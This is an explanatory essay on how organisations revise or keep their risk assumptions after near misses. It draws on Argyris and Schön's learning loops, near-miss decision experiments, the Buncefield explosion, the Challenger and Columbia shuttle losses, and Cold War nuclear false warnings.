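# How organisations revise their risk assumptions after near misses

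## Near misses, reviews and two kinds of learning

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck, a last barrier or somebody's timely action. Airlines, nuclear power companies, armed forces, space agencies, software firms and artificial intelligence companies all have near misses. Most respond with some kind of inquiry, and researchers in safety science and organisational studies have asked since the 1970s what such inquiries change. An organisation may repair the fault and go on as before, give up a belief that let the fault arise, or conclude from its escape that its beliefs were right all along. That last conclusion is sometimes sound but can be dangerous.

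Fields define near misses slightly differently. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) describes an older safety-science account in which a near miss is an accident sequence with a few elements missing. The European Union's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, has a similar definition, which covers events that might have harmed data or services, whether somebody stopped them or they simply came to nothing. Both definitions include accidents avoided through successful defence and those avoided through luck. This causes much of the difficulty in learning from near misses, because the two are very different evidence about how safe an organisation is.

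### An invented incident

A company stores solvent in twelve tanks and fills them at night. Each tank has a gauge that shows the level in the control room and a separate switch that should stop the pump if the liquid rises too far. A worker used to stand by the tank during filling, but the managers ended this practice two years ago, reasoning that the gauge and the switch would not both fail on the same night.

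One night the gauge on Tank 6 sticks. The controller sees a steady level, the pump keeps running, and the switch does not trip. Solvent spills over the rim into the concrete basin. A fitter who happens to be crossing the yard smells it and presses the emergency stop. Nothing ignites and nobody is hurt. The same gauge had stuck four times that year, and each time a technician freed it and closed the job.

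This is a near miss, and the fitter who ended it was not part of the depot's planned defences. If the tank one day explodes from the same causes, investigators will call the spill and the four earlier stickings precursors, meaning events that share causes with a later accident. Precursors usually look like maintenance jobs at the time, and people can identify them with confidence only in hindsight.

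The invented depot is modelled on a real oil depot where an explosion occurred in December 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators, sets out the causes. The gauge on one petrol tank had stuck 14 times in roughly the three months before the explosion. Sometimes supervisors freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in a contractor, but nobody established why it stuck. On the last night the backup switch was inoperable as well. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people.

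A company's risk model is its set of beliefs about what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would stop it. Some of the invented company's risk model is written in its hazard studies, and some is evident only in decisions such as the night rota. Its belief that the two devices will not fail together is a strategic assumption, a belief on which large decisions depend, in this case the decision to fill tanks with nobody beside them. If head office makes that belief official and teaches it at every depot as the way to work, it becomes doctrine. A post-incident review is any organised inquiry into the spill, whether the shift team holds it the next morning or a public commission takes two years over it.

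A strategic assumption can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose that the gauge and the switch each fail on one filling in 100. If the failures are independent, both devices fail together on one filling in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), or about once in 33 years for a company with 300 fillings a year. Now suppose that solvent residue gums up both devices, so that the switch fails half the time when the gauge has stuck. Both then fail together on one filling in 200 (1/100 × 1/2), or about every eight months, even though each device is individually as reliable as before. A technician who repairs both devices after the spill has done useful work but has learned nothing about which figure is right.

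### What each kind of learning would change

The usual terms for this difference come from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees, correcting errors without questioning the setting. Double-loop learning would be like a thermostat that questioned its orders. People in an organisation learn in a single loop when they correct an error within the stated policies, and in a double loop when they question the policies and objectives themselves. Argyris thought that nearly all learning in organisations was single-loop, and that errors became much harder to correct once the correction meant re-examining an objective or getting a person or department into trouble.

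At the solvent depot, single-loop learning would mean giving Tank 6 a new gauge, a clean switch and perhaps a weekly test of both. Double-loop learning would mean reconsidering whether the two devices fail independently, or whether the company should fill tanks at night with nobody there.

Argyris and Schön narrowed their definition of double-loop learning over time. In their 1978 book, as Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning* summarises it, double-loop learning modifies an organisation's underlying norms, policies and objectives. In their later *Organizational learning II*, learning is double-loop only if it changes the values by which the organisation judges its performance. Changing a strategy and the assumptions beneath it is still single-loop learning if those values stay the same. Their example is a chemical firm that sets up a research division to grow. The division's inventions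 do not fit the firm's familiar business, and the managers find that they cannot have both the growth and the predictability they want as they did before. Their learning is double-loop if they inquire into that conflict and rework what they want. If one faction merely overpowers the other, Argyris and Schön do not count the result as learning.

Under the narrower definition, a solvent company that stopped assuming failures were independent and brought back the night worker would still have done only single-loop learning if it kept judging its depots by the same standards of cost and safety. Double-loop learning would begin when the managers noticed that their staffing standard conflicted with their spill standard and changed one of them.

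The wider sense is more useful for near misses, because the depot's managers could have the right values and still be badly wrong about what prevents a fire. From here on, single-loop learning means correcting an error without changing the assumptions and aims behind it, and double-loop learning means correcting it by changing those assumptions or aims. Double-loop learning is not inherently better. *Organizational learning II* treats single-loop learning as sufficient wherever people can correct the error within their existing norms, and adds that a double-loop change can be undesirable. If the gauge stuck because of one bad spring, replacing the spring may be enough.

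### Four outcomes of a review

The depot's reviewers might replace the gauge and mend the switch without discussing night filling. That would be repair only, and the strategic assumption would remain because nobody had examined it.

Or they might take both devices apart, find residue in each, and conclude that the failures had a common cause. The company then stops assuming that the devices fail independently, and changes a decision based on that assumption by putting a worker back beside the tank or fitting a backup device that never touches the liquid.

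Reviewers can also examine the assumption seriously and keep it. Suppose they agree beforehand to end unattended filling if they find residue in both devices. They inspect all twelve tanks and find none. They trace the stuck gauge to a worn spring and the dead switch to a cable that a builder cut the week before, and years of maintenance records show no other night on which both devices failed. They keep the assumption because the evidence supports it.

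In the remaining case, the managers keep the assumption because they would not accept any outcome as evidence against it. They argue that the fitter's quick reaction proves the staff are alert, and that the basin would have held the solvent if he had not come. If the switch had worked, they would have taken that as proof that the depot was safe too. They may add that the depot has run for two years without a fire since they withdrew the night worker. Argyris and Schön call one form of this reasoning "superstitious learning", a term they borrow from the organisational theorist James March, in which people assume that one thing caused another because it came first. Argyris described the lessons that organisations learn most easily as "self-sealing", because they maintain the status quo.

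The last two reviews could end with the same rota and the same words in the minutes. Both are examples of belief-confirming learning, in which a review leaves the strategic assumptions at least as strong as before, with or without good reason. Reviews that lead only to repairs also count as belief-confirming. Learning is belief-changing only if, after the review, both a strategic assumption and a decision that rested on it have changed. Calling a review "belief-confirming" is therefore not a criticism, and an outsider cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the review deserves criticism.

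### The three-question test

Three questions separate the outcomes:

1. Which assumption was in force?
2. Could any finding have counted against it?
3. Did a decision that rested on it change, and did the change last?

Official documents may misstate what an organisation assumes about risk. Argyris and Schön distinguish an espoused theory, which people give to explain or justify what they do, from a theory-in-use, which an observer must infer from what they do. The depot's manual may require a worker beside any tank with a suspect gauge. If the gauge stuck four times and nobody ever stood there, the depot was in practice assuming that the switch would catch the error.

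Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, take a similar approach. They treat an organisation's beliefs about safety as the ones that influence its key decision makers, and consider actions before an accident better evidence of those beliefs than later testimony, which hindsight distorts. To infer beliefs from actions, a researcher has to assume that people acted reasonably given what they believed. The actions also have to have left evidence, fit one belief and conflict with the alternatives. A researcher cannot tell from actions alone whether a person was reasonable but held a false belief or was negligent and held a true one, so an answer to the first question is often a hypothesis.

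Rae and Alexander's main idea fits the second question. They call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The tests of the backup switch at Buncefield come close to this. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the people who installed and tested it thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Each test could therefore leave the switch inoperable while making everybody more confident in it.

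Rae and Alexander's definition needs care when applied to reviews. They look for activities that left beliefs unchanged, because outsiders can usually judge only in hindsight whether a belief was correct. But a fair inquiry into a true belief also leaves it unchanged, so a review should be judged by whether it could have reached a different conclusion. The clearest evidence that it could is a statement, made before the results are in, of what would change the decision, such as the depot reviewers' agreement about residue. Without such a statement, an outsider can still ask which facts the reviewers looked for and whether anyone had the standing to report an unwelcome one.

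On the third question, *Organizational learning II* calls an observable action that is new to the organisation the "most decisive test" of whether it has learned. It uses the phrase "near misses" for cases of almost learning, in which members gain an insight but never act on it, or act on it but only a few people understand it and the understanding is lost when they leave. Buncefield had an example of the first kind. In 2004 an independent audit recommended that the people who manage contractors should have competence to match the risk of the contract. The Competent Authority found that the site had done little if anything to follow this recommendation in the case of the contractor who looked after the gauge and the switch.

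How long a change lasts matters because a company can quietly reverse it. If the depot brings back its night worker in March and cuts the job in the next budget, with no new evidence about the devices, it is relying on its old assumption again. But leaving a decision unchanged is not a failure if the answer to the second question was a clear yes.

### Why completed actions do not settle the matter

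After most incidents, the organisation draws up a list of actions and reports how many it has completed. The solvent company might complete thirty actions, including new gauges on all twelve tanks, a refresher course and a better fault log, and still fill tanks at night on the untested belief that the devices fail independently. The list records work done, and it contains no action to test an assumption that nobody questioned.

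Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, found that organisations often don't check whether their remedies work. They divided the work that follows an incident into 11 steps, from reporting to evaluation, and analysed complete answers from 303 Dutch safety professionals. Respondents named evaluation most often as their organisation's main bottleneck (20 per cent), just ahead of reporting (19 per cent). Some commented that evaluators often checked only whether the remedy had been carried out. The researchers also studied three companies from the inside and found no example of anyone checking whether an action had prevented further incidents. Actions aimed at the more complex underlying causes often remained undone.

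Drupsteen and colleagues also estimated that organisations used less than 10 per cent of their "learning potential". They multiplied the shares of respondents who thought each of four stages went well (65, 60, 51 and 38 per cent), which gives about 8 per cent. This treats success at one stage as independent of success at the others, much as the depot's managers treated their gauge and switch. If the same well-run organisations do well at every stage, the true share could be as high as 38 per cent. The finding about evaluation is better supported because the survey and the company visits agree on it, although the visits covered only three companies and the survey measured the opinions of safety staff.

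Completed actions can even make an assumption harder to question. Argyris advised a newspaper whose top managers were locked in rivalry. Most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix it. A year after both were in place, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new system. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that the system had made it less likely that anyone could deal with it.

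### Three views of what to expect

Rae and Alexander observe that the main theories of organisational accidents all claim that organisations could prevent accidents if they were better at updating their beliefs. The theorists disagree about why organisations fail to do so, and they seldom examine individual events in which a belief could have changed but did not. A near miss followed by a review is such an event, and there are three broad views of how it usually turns out.

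One view is that near misses reassure people, who then see the hazard as smaller and accept more of it. Another is that organisations protect their doctrine, because too many plans, budgets and reputations depend on it for reviewers to overturn it freely. The more hopeful view is that organisations can learn without an accident. Its defenders point to high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than one would expect from their hazards.

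## The view that near misses reassure

Most near misses end much as successes do. The aircraft lands safely, for example, or the tank does not catch fire. According to the view that near misses reassure, people judge the event by its outcome, feel safer than before and take a larger risk next time. The evidence comes from experiments on individual choices and from the history of the American space shuttle, where two fatal accidents followed years of damage that had not destroyed a shuttle.

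### The manager and the rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), which they wrote with Peter Madsen, describes the story. The manager is launching an unmanned spacecraft and, short of time, skips a peer review and an investigation into a possible design flaw. In one version the craft works. In another the flaw causes trouble after launch, but the sun happens to be at an angle that lets the craft keep sending data. In the last version the angle is unlucky and the mission fails.

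Participants rated the manager about equally after the success and the near miss, but their ratings after the failure differed significantly. Yet the near-miss manager and the failed manager had made the same decisions and run into the same flaw, and their outcomes differed only because of the position of the sun. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that when an organisation fails to hold managers to account for near misses, both the organisation and the managers lose a chance to learn.

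To study risky choices as well as ratings, the researchers also had people operate a simulated Mars rover. Each day the participants read a weather report and decided whether to drive. On the second day a severe sandstorm was almost certain, and a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of those told nothing about earlier storms.

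One of Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary screenshots shows the failure data and a final paragraph about near misses. The comparison group did not see that paragraph. Because this was the only difference between the two groups, the design gives good grounds for thinking that the near-miss information caused the riskier choices.

### Calculated risk and felt risk

Participants in both groups of the rover experiment gave the chance of wheel failure as 40 per cent, including those who chose to drive. A lower estimate would have made the drivers' choice easy to understand, and a run of safe passages can sometimes justify one.

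Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating calculated risk from felt risk. Calculated risk is the statistical probability of failure, which a person works out by following rules. Felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems. They suggest that it comes from association, so remembering storms that did no harm makes the next storm seem milder. Suppose a day's driving earns 30 points, wrecking the rover loses 100, and the chance of wrecking it is 40 per cent. The expected loss is 40 points, which is more than the driving earns. Somebody who remembers several harmless storms can do this sum correctly and still drive, because a 40 per cent risk no longer feels high.

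This result complicates incident reviews. After the spill, the managers of the solvent depot could leave every probability in their hazard study unchanged and still become more willing to fill tanks unattended. A reviewer who compared only the written estimates would miss this change, because it would appear only in the managers' decisions. Rae and Alexander advise looking at decisions in any case to find out what an organisation believes about safety.

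Researchers agree less about the mechanism than about the effect. In the later essay *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes the behaviour to how bad people expect the consequences to be, rather than to any new estimate of likelihood. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people's general appetite for risk stayed the same across conditions, while their optimism rose after a harmless near miss and statistically explained part of the link between near misses and their choices. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes the behaviour to base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often such ventures fail in general and too much to the details of the case before them. In remarks reprinted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or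 Failures?* (2012), Tinsley adds that people protect their egos by crediting good outcomes to what they controlled. Several of these explanations could be true together, but they would call for different remedies. A reminder of the failure rate should help against base-rate neglect, but would do little for a rover driver who already knows the rate and is not troubled by it.

### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

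Some near misses frighten people rather than reassure them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, traced the difference to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that did not occur (a resilient near miss) infer that their house or oil rig can withstand the hazard, while those who see a disaster that almost occurred (a vulnerable near miss) infer that it could easily happen next time.

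Both readings fit the same facts. One manager at the solvent depot could truthfully report that the basin held and the fitter responded within moments, and another that the depot avoided a fire only because someone happened to be passing.

Tinsley and colleagues tested the idea on decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water with a storm approaching. Their participants ranged from people with no special knowledge to people with experience of the hazard. Across these settings, people who saw the earlier event as an avoided disaster made riskier choices, while information that emphasised how close the harm had come led to more precautions. Expertise does not seem to protect people much from this effect. An earlier paper, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*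 (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), covered flood insurance as well as evacuation, and according to a press release on Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public became less protective.

Seeing a near miss as a sign of vulnerability may only undo the false comfort, leaving people about as careful as if nothing had happened rather than more careful. In the first of the 2015 experiments, people who heard of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane than those who heard of a near miss with obvious damage and those who heard of no near miss at all.

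The experiments also cover a narrower range of events than the term "near miss" usually does. Tinsley and colleagues restrict it to good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute heroic rescues. If the depot's backup switch had tripped as designed, many safety managers would still have recorded a near miss, but there would have been some reason to feel reassured about the switch. The experiments show that people are too comfortable after a lucky escape, but not that they are too comfortable after a successful defence.

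### How well the effect holds up

Other researchers have found similar reactions. The economists Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite an experiment on cyberattacks by Rosoff and colleagues (2013) and field data from Kunreuther and colleagues (1978). In the field data, people who had escaped flood damage by luck tended to let their flood insurance lapse. These data are valuable because the risk and the money were real.

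The economists' own experiment had a different result. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) paid 160 people to trade insurance against losses decided by a roulette wheel. One of the wheel's 18 fields was black, and if the wheel stopped there, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of experimental money. A policy was therefore worth 1 unit on average (18 × 1/18). A near miss was a spin that stopped on either field next to the black one. Participants could see the odds, which never changed.

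Some participants stated privately what a policy was worth to them, under a procedure that made honesty the best strategy. Their valuations did not change significantly after a near miss. Others traded in a market where the price depended on everybody's bids. Buyers in this market raised their bids by about 0.26 units after a near miss, compared with an average bid of about 2.2 across the whole experiment. They became more cautious, the opposite of what the rover drivers did. The economists suspect that traders were responding to how they thought others might react.

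This is a real but limited challenge to the idea that near misses always embolden people. Only 16 buyers gave valuations without knowing other people's bids, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that a near miss could have reduced what they would pay by up to about a fifth. The kind of near miss may matter too. Heinrich and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2017), who also used a roulette wheel, found people more cautious when it stopped just before the losing field and bolder when it stopped just after. Most of the near misses in the insurance experiment happened to be of the first kind. A wheel about to reach the losing field looks like a disaster still coming, so both results may fit the distinction between vulnerable and resilient readings. However, Heinrich and colleagues say that any account of how their participants saw the near misses is speculative.

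They also note that the earlier studies relied on hypothetical scenarios. The criticism is fair for most of that work, but Dillon and Tinsley's screenshots show that students in at least one of the 2008 experiments read a description of payoffs. A bigger difference is that people often say a rover or rocket joint is robust because it has survived earlier use, but nobody can persuade themselves of this about a roulette wheel after several spins.

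Field studies give mixed results. Dillon's essay recounts work by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) on South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave. In *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire*, residents rated the risk lower after the fire, as the reassurance view predicts, but their intentions to take nine precautions increased. They may have been right to lower their estimates, since a fire burns the fuel that the next one would need. Intentions are weaker evidence than completed precautions, but the result suggests that people can feel safer without becoming less careful, so felt risk alone is an unreliable guide to behaviour.

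There is good evidence that learning of a harmless near miss can make people more willing to take risks when they decide alone about a hazard described in writing. There is less evidence about how often this happens outside experiments, and hardly any of these studies examine decisions made by organisations.

### Normalisation of deviance and the O-rings

Tinsley has argued more recently that dysfunctional leadership sometimes explains why organisations do not learn from near misses, but that basic psychological factors also contribute. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had instead looked for the explanation in the rules and routines an organisation uses to decide what counts as a problem. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from it.

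Her case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by more than a millimetre, but the joint held.

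Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, went through the same steps each time engineers noticed a sign of danger in the booster joints. The organisations formally acknowledged that the risk had increased. Engineers then ran tests and calculations and concluded that the joint would still seal. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return became evidence in the next review, and after several rounds engineers expected to find some O-ring erosion when they opened a booster. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights before the Challenger accident, and on seven of those flights joints between the segments had damaged O-rings.

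Vaughan used "deviance" to refer to hardware not performing as its designers had predicted. The organisation gradually redefined that performance as acceptable. The word can wrongly suggest that managers broke the rules, but on her account they mostly followed them and filled in the right forms before each launch.

On one space shuttle flight before the Challenger accident, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only when a cut reached the full radius, so officials described the difference as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote in an appendix to the commission's 1986 report. A safety factor is a margin beyond the conditions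 that engineers designed for, but nobody had designed for erosion or could reliably predict how deep it would be on the next flight.

NASA's reviews never overturned the strategic assumption that the joints were safe enough to fly. NASA did change the technical standard beneath it, from no erosion to erosion within a limit, and each change made the assumption easier to keep. NASA studied its near misses closely and revised its beliefs, but the revisions always allowed the next launch.

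By 1985 the warnings were getting worse. Hot gas leaked past rings on a cold-weather flight in January, and in April it burned through one ring in a different joint and damaged the backup behind it. The booster project then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until the problem was resolved, but waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

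On the evening before the last launch, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius). They based that limit on the January flight, the coldest until then, when the seals had performed badly. Even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch were treating a near miss as the limit of safe experience. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The commission's explanation is close to the one psychologists would give. It found that NASA and Thiokol accepted a growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'"

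### The foam strikes

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. As *Columbia* climbed on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

Foam had been falling off the tank since the first flight. NASA's original requirements prohibited debris strikes that endangered the shuttle, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), foam came loose on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which there were usable pictures. Most of it did minor damage to the heat-resistant tiles, which technicians repaired before the next flight. Over time, managers stopped treating foam as a threat to the crew and came to treat it as a maintenance matter, a question of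 how long repairs would take.

The clearest test of this view came three months before the *Columbia* accident. When *Atlantis* launched on mission STS-112 on 7 October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near the struts that joined the shuttle's nose to the tank. The foam missed the shuttle but dented a metal ring on one of the boosters. The foam that struck *Columbia* came from the same place on its tank.

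NASA managers could declare such an event an in-flight anomaly, which the programme then had to resolve, or formally justify flying with, before the next launch. They had done this for the earlier losses of bipod foam they knew about, and the group that analysed launch photographs recommended doing so again. Instead, the managers told the fuel tank project to find the cause and set a deadline that let two more shuttles fly before the answer was due, the second of which was *Columbia*.

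The tank project still had to defend flying at the review for the next mission, STS-113, on 31 October. It argued that foam had caused no damage threatening a shuttle's safety in 112 flights, that nobody had changed the design or the way workers applied the foam, and that further foam loss was no more or less likely than before. It concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". Even if true, these claims did not show what a large piece of foam would do to a wing. If the risk had been unacceptable on earlier flights, it still was. The reviewers accepted the argument, and STS-113 flew safely in November.

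The programme could have obtained the missing information before the accident. In July 2003 the board's investigators used a gas gun to fire a block of foam at a section of wing, and the foam punched a hole about 40 centimetres across. Before the accident, the programme had kept its belief about foam without running a test that could have contradicted it. This fails the second question of the three-question test because, at the October review, the programme counted earlier safe returns as support for the belief and did not look for evidence against it.

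### Single minds and organisational routines

The experiments help to explain why nobody raised an alarm after STS-112. Even the NASA staff who rated the fictional manager saw a harmless escape as a success, and the slide that argued from 112 flights used the same reasoning as the rover drivers. But each driver decided once, alone, and had been told the odds, whereas shuttle managers decided in groups over two decades and had no agreed figure for the risk. Feynman found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. A bias in individual judgement cannot easily explain why successive people in the same posts reached the same conclusion for so long.

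Some engineers were not reassured. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, looked at the same O-ring damage as his managers and warned them in a memo of a "catastrophe of the highest order". During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers tried three times to obtain pictures of the wing from orbit, and managers did not pursue the requests. In Tinsley's terms, some people inside the organisation held the vulnerable reading, but it did not prevail. Dillon's essay leaves open which experience will dominate when some decision makers have had resilient near misses, others have had vulnerable ones, and they share them. At NASA the answer depended a good deal on rank and on who had the burden of proof. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the engineers had to show that it was unsafe to fly, and they could not do so to the standard NASA expected with the data they had.

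Vaughan's account explains these facts better. Written classifications and precedents remain after the people who created them leave, so a problem accepted at one review is treated as already accepted at the next. A new manager can inherit that decision without feeling any personal relief. Unlike explanations based on recklessness, her account also shows why honest and competent people could take part.

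Vaughan studied *Challenger* because it exploded. Most organisations live with recurring faults, and many are probably right to, so a history of one disaster cannot show how often accepting an anomaly leads to an accident. It also cannot separate the effect of past near misses from the effects of schedules, budgets and a demand for numerical proof, since all were present together. The *Columbia* case is useful partly because it happened after Vaughan published her theory and followed the pattern closely. The *Columbia* investigation board's endorsement of the theory is weaker evidence, because Vaughan testified to the board and then helped with its report.

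Some evidence links the two levels. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's safety climate that Madsen co-wrote. The study found that people recognised more near misses when the organisation emphasised a project's significance and when leaders stressed safety relative to goals such as efficiency. "We tend to over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened," Madsen said, but he thought that effective leadership could change this. If he is right, what an organisation rewards can strengthen or weaken the bias that the experiments found.

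One email in the board's report does not fit the reassurance view well. While *Columbia* was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing its flight, told a colleague that the argument for clearing STS-113 to fly after the October strike "was lousy then and still is". She had seen that a record of safe returns did not show foam to be safe, yet her team went on treating the strike on *Columbia* as a maintenance problem. The board pointed out that calling foam a danger to the crew could have delayed the following missions, when NASA was under heavy pressure to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004.

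## The view that organisations protect their doctrine

Linda Ham's email is hard to explain as misperception, because she had seen the flaw in the argument for flying. People who hold the doctrine view think that members of an organisation often see what an incident implies, as Ham did, but that acting on it would do too much harm to somebody powerful. They think the harm is greatest when the incident casts doubt on doctrine.

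The misperception and doctrine views lead to different expectations. If misperception is the main obstacle, reviewers would sincerely feel safe, and better information about how close the harm came would change their minds. If interest and power matter more, some insiders would worry in private while the organisation reassured outsiders. The terms of the review would exclude the doctrine, and the resulting changes would not burden any powerful group. Nuclear command is a good case for comparing these expectations because its doctrine is explicit and governments have released many of the records.

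### Embarrassment, blame and secrecy

Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for habits and policies that spare people embarrassment or threat and so stop anyone from finding out what caused the embarrassment or threat. Suppose the manager of the solvent depot opens the review of the spill by inviting every concern, then adds that head office has already settled night staffing. The message contradicts itself, but the supervisors act as if it did not. They report the sticking gauge and leave out the rota. Nobody mentions that the rota was off limits, and if an auditor asks, everybody can truthfully say that the manager invited them to speak.

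Argyris thought such routines lasted because people could not discuss the forbidden subject or the fact that it was forbidden. He also thought most people learned the routines as tact. The doctrine view therefore does not depend on malice or conspiracy, and replacing the depot's manager might change very little.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity) and spread too fast for anyone to stop them (tight coupling). Serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, he argued, and the design causes them. Investigators nevertheless tend to start with the operator, and Perrow thought they did so because other findings have worse consequences for owners and managers. Blaming the design exposes the owners to shutdowns and rebuilding, and blaming management threatens the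 people in charge, while blaming the operator requires only better training. At the depot, a finding against the controller would require one refresher course, while a finding against unattended filling would require paying someone to work nights at every site.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and the more hopeful theory of high-reliability researchers against the history of American nuclear weapons. He ended up more pessimistic than Perrow. Teaching slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list his four reasons: the dark side of discipline, conflicts of interest, constraints on learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety and reliability.

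Military discipline makes crews follow procedures reliably, but Sagan worried that it also breeds a loyalty that leads people to hide mistakes from outsiders and sometimes from their own superiors. He also argued that learning from a near miss is hard because its causes are often ambiguous and the people who write the report may be the ones a frank report would blame. Crews who expect punishment report less, and secrecy keeps one command from hearing about another's errors. High-reliability researchers dispute how far these pressures prevail.

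*Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* presents a formal model in which political conflict can distort learning even without secrecy. In the model, leaders who can already build a coalition for change have no need to investigate first, so they change things without learning. Other leaders commission inquiries in the hope of winning the support they lack, but often fail. Divided organisations therefore often learn a good deal but change nothing. If the model is right, a thorough inquiry is weak evidence that anyone had the power to act on its results.

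### A test tape and a satellite

During the Cold War the United States planned for a Soviet nuclear attack that might come with almost no notice. Missiles launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines could take much less. American doctrine therefore relied on rapid warning. Satellites and radars would detect a launch within minutes, and bombers would prepare to escape at the first sign. Each of the three groups of false warnings examined here could have led reviewers to question that reliance.

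The earliest of these near misses came on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, that an attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a simulation tape was playing when a satellite appeared on the instruments. The operators saw the tape's simulated missile and a real object at the same time, and each made the other more believable. According to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, this and eight other Cold War incidents were covered up at first.

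The crisis ended peacefully, which made it harder to learn from the accidents that happened during it. Katzenstein (2025) writes in *The Missiles of 1962* that people originally told the story as a victory for cool heads and shrewd manoeuvres because of how it ended. Kennedy and Khrushchev drew a more cautious lesson, that leaders should stay out of crises that might get out of control. That advice concerned how leaders should behave and did not address the warning system.

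On 9 November 1979, test data again caused a false warning of a Soviet attack. Software that simulated a missile strike was running as a test on NORAD's computers when its output appeared on the live warning display. The same warning appeared at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reproduces many of the official documents.

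Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander told the Air Force in March 1980 that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, but he also wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

NORAD's briefers told Senator Gary Hart that officers had judged almost from the outset that the warning was very probably false. A later National Security Archive posting reports in its headline that, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The accounts are hard to reconcile, and the reassuring one came from NORAD, whose own performance was in question.

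### Did NORAD fail to learn from 1962?

Sagan's comparison of the 1962 and 1979 errors is central to his case that the command learned little. On both occasions, people ran a simulated attack on equipment that was also monitoring for real ones, but the technical failures were different. In 1962 the tape was running at the Moorestown radar site, which the military had hurriedly assigned to watch Cuba, and a passing satellite made the false attack more convincing. In 1979 the fault arose inside the headquarters computers, with no outside object involved, and engineers could not reproduce it. A general rule against testing on live equipment would probably have prevented the second error, but a narrow repair at Moorestown would not have.

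According to the briefing to Hart, NORAD officials had recognised the danger of testing on the live computers and recommended a separate system, but their request had been turned down for "lack of funds". This supports the doctrine view better than the misperception view, because the people nearest the hazard understood it but lacked the power to pay for the remedy. It is weaker evidence that doctrine was being protected, since the dispute was about money and a separate test computer would have made rapid warning more reliable.

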